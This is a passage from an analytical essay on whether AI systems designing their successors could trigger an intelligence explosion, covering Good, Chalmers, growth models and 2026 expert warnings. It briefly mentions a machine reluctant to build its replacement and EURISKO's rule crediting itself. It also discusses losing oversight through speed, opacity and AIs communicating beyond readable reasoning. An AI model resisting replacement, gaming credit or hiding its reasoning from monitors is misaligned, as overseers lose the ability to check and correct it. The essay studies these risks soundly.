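Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous draughts program, published a refutation in Science that September. A machine "is not a genie" and has no will, he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

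But Wiener's argument doesn't require a machine with a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, and it ruins him because he finds out too late. Samuel's remark about intentions that follow from the programmer's rules also leaves room for results the programmer didn't intend. EURISKO's rule H59 arose from rules Lenat had written, yet it assigned itself credit for discoveries in a way he never intended.

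Samuel (1981) returned to the subject two decades later in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He called Wiener's later concern "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He added that in 1952 Wiener had made the opposite mistake of expecting computers to remain severely limited. Twenty years of experience supported Samuel's view, but he also noted that people had mainly used computers to store and process information. That experience is weak evidence about machines that do most of the designing.

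### Good's argument and the premise it depends on

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, applied the idea of acceleration to design itself. In a 1959 lecture, which the quotation page *Irving John Good* excerpts, he said that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. In steps, it goes like this:

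1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

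People often quote Good without the proviso in the last step, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how people could control it. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the whole passage. The proviso is odd because people would have to trust the machine's advice before they could check it independently, so the docility would have to come from somewhere else. In 1959 Good had said more plainly that the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

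Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he expected one before 2000.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers says that the argument depends here on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

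Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. The forty-ninth successor is then more than 100 times as capable as the first machine. Now suppose, as Chalmers does, that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain never reaches 22%:

$$1.10\times 1.05\times 1.025\times 1.0125\times\cdots\approx 1.21$$

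In both cases every machine designs a better one, but only the first case leads to an explosion. Good's premises don't determine which case is real.

Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible. He suggests that Turing was not enormously better at designing things than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of the kind. This is a single comparison, and Turing's work drew on many other people's. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument. He also points out that the thesis might hold only for programming ability, in which case other abilities, such as settling political disputes, would improve only to the extent that they correlated with it.

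In his reply to critics, Chalmers retells a parody of the argument that a teacher at his Berkeley talk offered him. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher, and training teachers is a kind of teaching, so superteachers would train still better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better, partly because brains can take in only so much. AI may well differ from teaching in this respect, but showing that it does requires evidence about AI, which Good's premises don't provide. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article discussed the proportionality thesis.

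### Three ways to lose control

Even during an intelligence explosion, people might still set the goals, test the machines' proposals and reject any they didn't want. The argument that people would lose control needs a further claim about speed, opacity or inheritance.

Faster design takes away human control if designs take effect before anyone can check them. Suppose a safety review takes two weeks, and AI agents can produce a better model every three days. If the company uses only models that have passed review, the reviewers set the pace, and the company adopts one new model every two weeks. It loses control if it stops waiting for reviews, or if a model can do serious harm before anyone has decided to use it.

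*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of waiting time as the delay before an improvement in AI increases research ability. A review lengthens the delay, and competition gives a company a reason to shorten it. Transformer's September 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage, which is a strong incentive to remove people from the process. The claim about speed therefore depends partly on how companies and governments will behave.

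People lose control of a design if nobody can understand it and no test can make up for that. Wiener observed that automatic programming already left designers without "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which a machine reached its conclusions. Today's AI models are much harder to understand than the draughts program he discussed, but whether people lose control also depends on how well they can test the models. NASA's engineers could test their evolved antenna almost completely without explaining every bend. Nobody has a comparably complete test for a model that does open-ended research.

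People already can't read the weights of the models they train, so automated design didn't create this problem. Researchers partly get round it by reading the reasoning that many models write in plain English before they answer. Transformer's article warns that this could stop working if AI systems communicated mainly with each other, in code or languages of their own. Automation would also make the problem worse if people stopped understanding the training procedures.

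People lose control of design if a flaw in one system affects how it builds the next and every check misses it. Von Neumann described this mechanism in 1949, noting that a fault in his machine's description would pass to its offspring. Chalmers applies a similar idea to values. He writes that even if people give a machine values they approve of, a crisis might force it to build a powerful successor without time to get the successor's values right.

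Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose that each new system has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that its checks miss, and that nobody later finds and removes such flaws. After 50 generations, the chance that the line has at least one is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

People have decades to notice if each generation takes a year, but less than a year if each takes a week. By the same calculation, a later check that caught most old flaws would keep the risk from building up. Like Wheeler's second compiler, such a check should have a different origin from the systems it examines.

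The difficulty of passing on values could also slow an intelligence explosion. Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by becoming larger. Chalmers likewise says that machines' disinclination to build successors could prevent an explosion.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

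Economists have turned the proportionality thesis into something people can try to measure. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given number of chips can do with it, and let *I* be the research input. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=S^{\,1-\beta}\,I^{\,\lambda}$$

The exponent λ measures how much additional research input speeds up progress. Doubling the input makes progress 2<sup>λ</sup> times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

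Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research, so *I* is proportional to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *I*, and leaving out a constant, gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=S^{\,\lambda-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of the software. Each time *S* doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

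| λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in every row. Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With λ at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Nothing physical can grow like that, so the equation must stop being true before then, but the equation doesn't show whether that would happen after two more doublings or twenty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes three possible results of recursive self-improvement: an explosion, progress that is only some number of times faster, and gains that soon fizzle out.

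In an early version of the argument, from 1996, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers. If the designers are AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This is a very favourable case, in which λ is 1 and β is 0 in the equation, so improvements never get harder to find. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from hardware trends.

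### What the estimates can tell us

董 reports the estimates that a group of prominent researchers relied on in September 2026 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Studies of past progress in three areas of AI research put the ratio at about 1.2 to 1.9. If research became fully automated and the ratio stayed in this range, progress might be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

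The range is wider than it looks. For progress to become ten times as fast, *S* has to grow by a factor of

$$10^{\,1/(\lambda-\beta)}$$

With β again at 1, a ratio of 1.9 means the software must become about 13 times better, while a ratio of 1.2 means it must become 100,000 times better. Both ratios are central estimates, so the uncertainty around each adds to this difference.

The past may also be a poor guide because people did the research then, and they had more computing power almost every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in AI algorithms has historically depended on this growth. The estimates are too high if researchers get credit for gains that came from more chips.

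They also made a rough calculation for current AI research, in which people still do much of the work. For progress to speed up by itself, each one-point rise in AI capability on Epoch AI's index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the real figure at about 9% since programming agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That was below the threshold, but the figure had been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass 15% in the near future.

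These results are compatible because the ratio of 1.2 to 1.9 applies to fully automated research, while the 9% applies to research that still depends on people. The 9% is also based on people's reports of their own productivity, which they can easily overestimate.

A ratio above 1 would not settle the whole question either. *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates the claim that a quantity, such as intelligence, grows at an accelerating rate from the claim that this growth leads to a discontinuity in human history. The equation deals only with the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could become very good at improving its own software without becoming much better at the broader work the economy needs.

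### Replies to the argument

The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that machines designing machines would be much of a break with the past, because the newest tools, together with all the older ones, have always been used to build the next. If a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, he argues, other bottlenecks would soon appear, such as chip production and energy, so an intelligence explosion would require the whole economy to explode. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply before, but sees little sign of another such acceleration in recent trends.

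The history of chip design supports him, but only for a process in which people still did the research, so it can't show whether the old pace would last without human designers, the slowest part of that process. His point about other bottlenecks is stronger and applies most directly to computing power.

The equation above treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, and these take chips. Suppose that research input depends equally on AI labour and on computing power for experiments, and that the supply of computing power is fixed:

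$$I=S^{1/2}\times C^{1/2}$$

Doubling *S* now raises *I* by only about 41%, so the ratio has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, and the highest central estimate is 1.9. Better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would recover some of the loss by letting the same chips run more experiments. Companies can buy more chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit how many. Nobody has measured well how far AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and whether an explosion is possible could depend on this.

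The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He thinks progress usually comes from many small innovations that firms copy, buy and sell. A single project would depend on everyone else's improvements, so it couldn't suddenly race ahead alone. American toolmakers spread innovations in a similar way when they applied solutions from gunmaking to bicycle manufacturing.

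AI development is less spread out than toolmaking was, because few companies can afford the computing power to train the largest models, and a company can use a model internally without selling it. Hanson's view may still be the better guide to who gains, but it is less reassuring about control, because growth across a whole economy could also be too fast for people to check, and no single company could stop it.

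In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson suggested that intelligence is already growing without AI, through cultural development and rising IQ scores. Chalmers replied that the scores rise by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years. Hanson also proposed handling conflict between people and machines like conflict between generations, with laws and contracts under which the older generation pays the younger for its loyalty. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer machines far more powerful than themselves, or that such machines would have much reason to respect human law.

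Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI will automate AI research but disagrees with the usual picture of how. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes many specialised tools that each make some part of the research easier. For example, researchers once worked out by hand how a neural network's error changes with each of its weights, a slow calculation that they had to redo for every new type of model. Once software did this for them, far more people could build such networks. Drexler expects people to combine tools like this into larger and larger automated workflows, without any single AI system having to rewrite itself or have its own aims.

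If Drexler is right, people can automate research without building the kind of agent that might resist them. That would remove one reason for fear, and Drexler argues that open systems that people can steer are just as useful as a single opaque agent. But the claims about speed and opacity don't depend on such an agent. Wiener's bottle factory had no aims of its own, and a network of tools can produce changes faster than anyone reads them. Drexler also describes coordinating the tools as a task in itself, so AI could take that over too unless people choose to keep it.

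### What AI researchers expect

In a 2025 study, 25 AI researchers gave their views on automating AI research. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two said it could lead to an intelligence explosion, and that 20 rated it a "severe and urgent" risk. The group was small, and "could" does not indicate how likely they thought an explosion was. But the answers show that the idea is no longer confined to people outside the field, as it largely was in 2010, when Chalmers complained that academics ignored it.

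Estimates of the size of the effect vary enormously. Transformer's article cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggesting that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. It also cites Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who thinks capabilities could rise a thousandfold within a year. In the same article, Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate software engineering, said that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own. That judgment is already out of date, given what Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026. Erdil also said that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder. That point still holds, since no company claims to have done it.

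The most prominent warning so far is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which 22 researchers published in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to a summary by GovAI, the research organisation where Alan Chan works, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. As these systems helped to build better successors, the workforce would grow again. GovAI says preliminary evidence suggests that this growth could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

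The paper does not predict an intelligence explosion. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the researchers accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could stall or prevent one. They describe three dangers: AI abilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight of automated research, and one company or country could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. In the last case, some people would still control the technology, but hardly anyone could check how they used it.

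The authors work in the field, and several would face the regulation they ask for, which makes the warning more credible. They may also be inclined to think that their own field is about to change the world. Their case for an intelligence explosion depends on the ratio of 1.2 to 1.9 holding in conditions that nobody has observed. The claim that people are losing oversight depends less on this assumption and could be true even without an explosion. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that Dawn Song, a co-author who works at Meta, said people could no longer monitor AI agents' work without the help of other AI.

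Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the companies, require them to report how much of their research is automated, and be able to limit how fast AI abilities grow. They also propose monitoring high-stakes experiments, with the power to interrupt them, and drawing up emergency plans. A limit on pace would address the problem of speed directly by giving reviewers more time, but it would help less with a flaw that they can't see however long they look.

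Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people or machines not to go ahead. He once discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government probably wouldn't try to prevent such machines from being built, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first.
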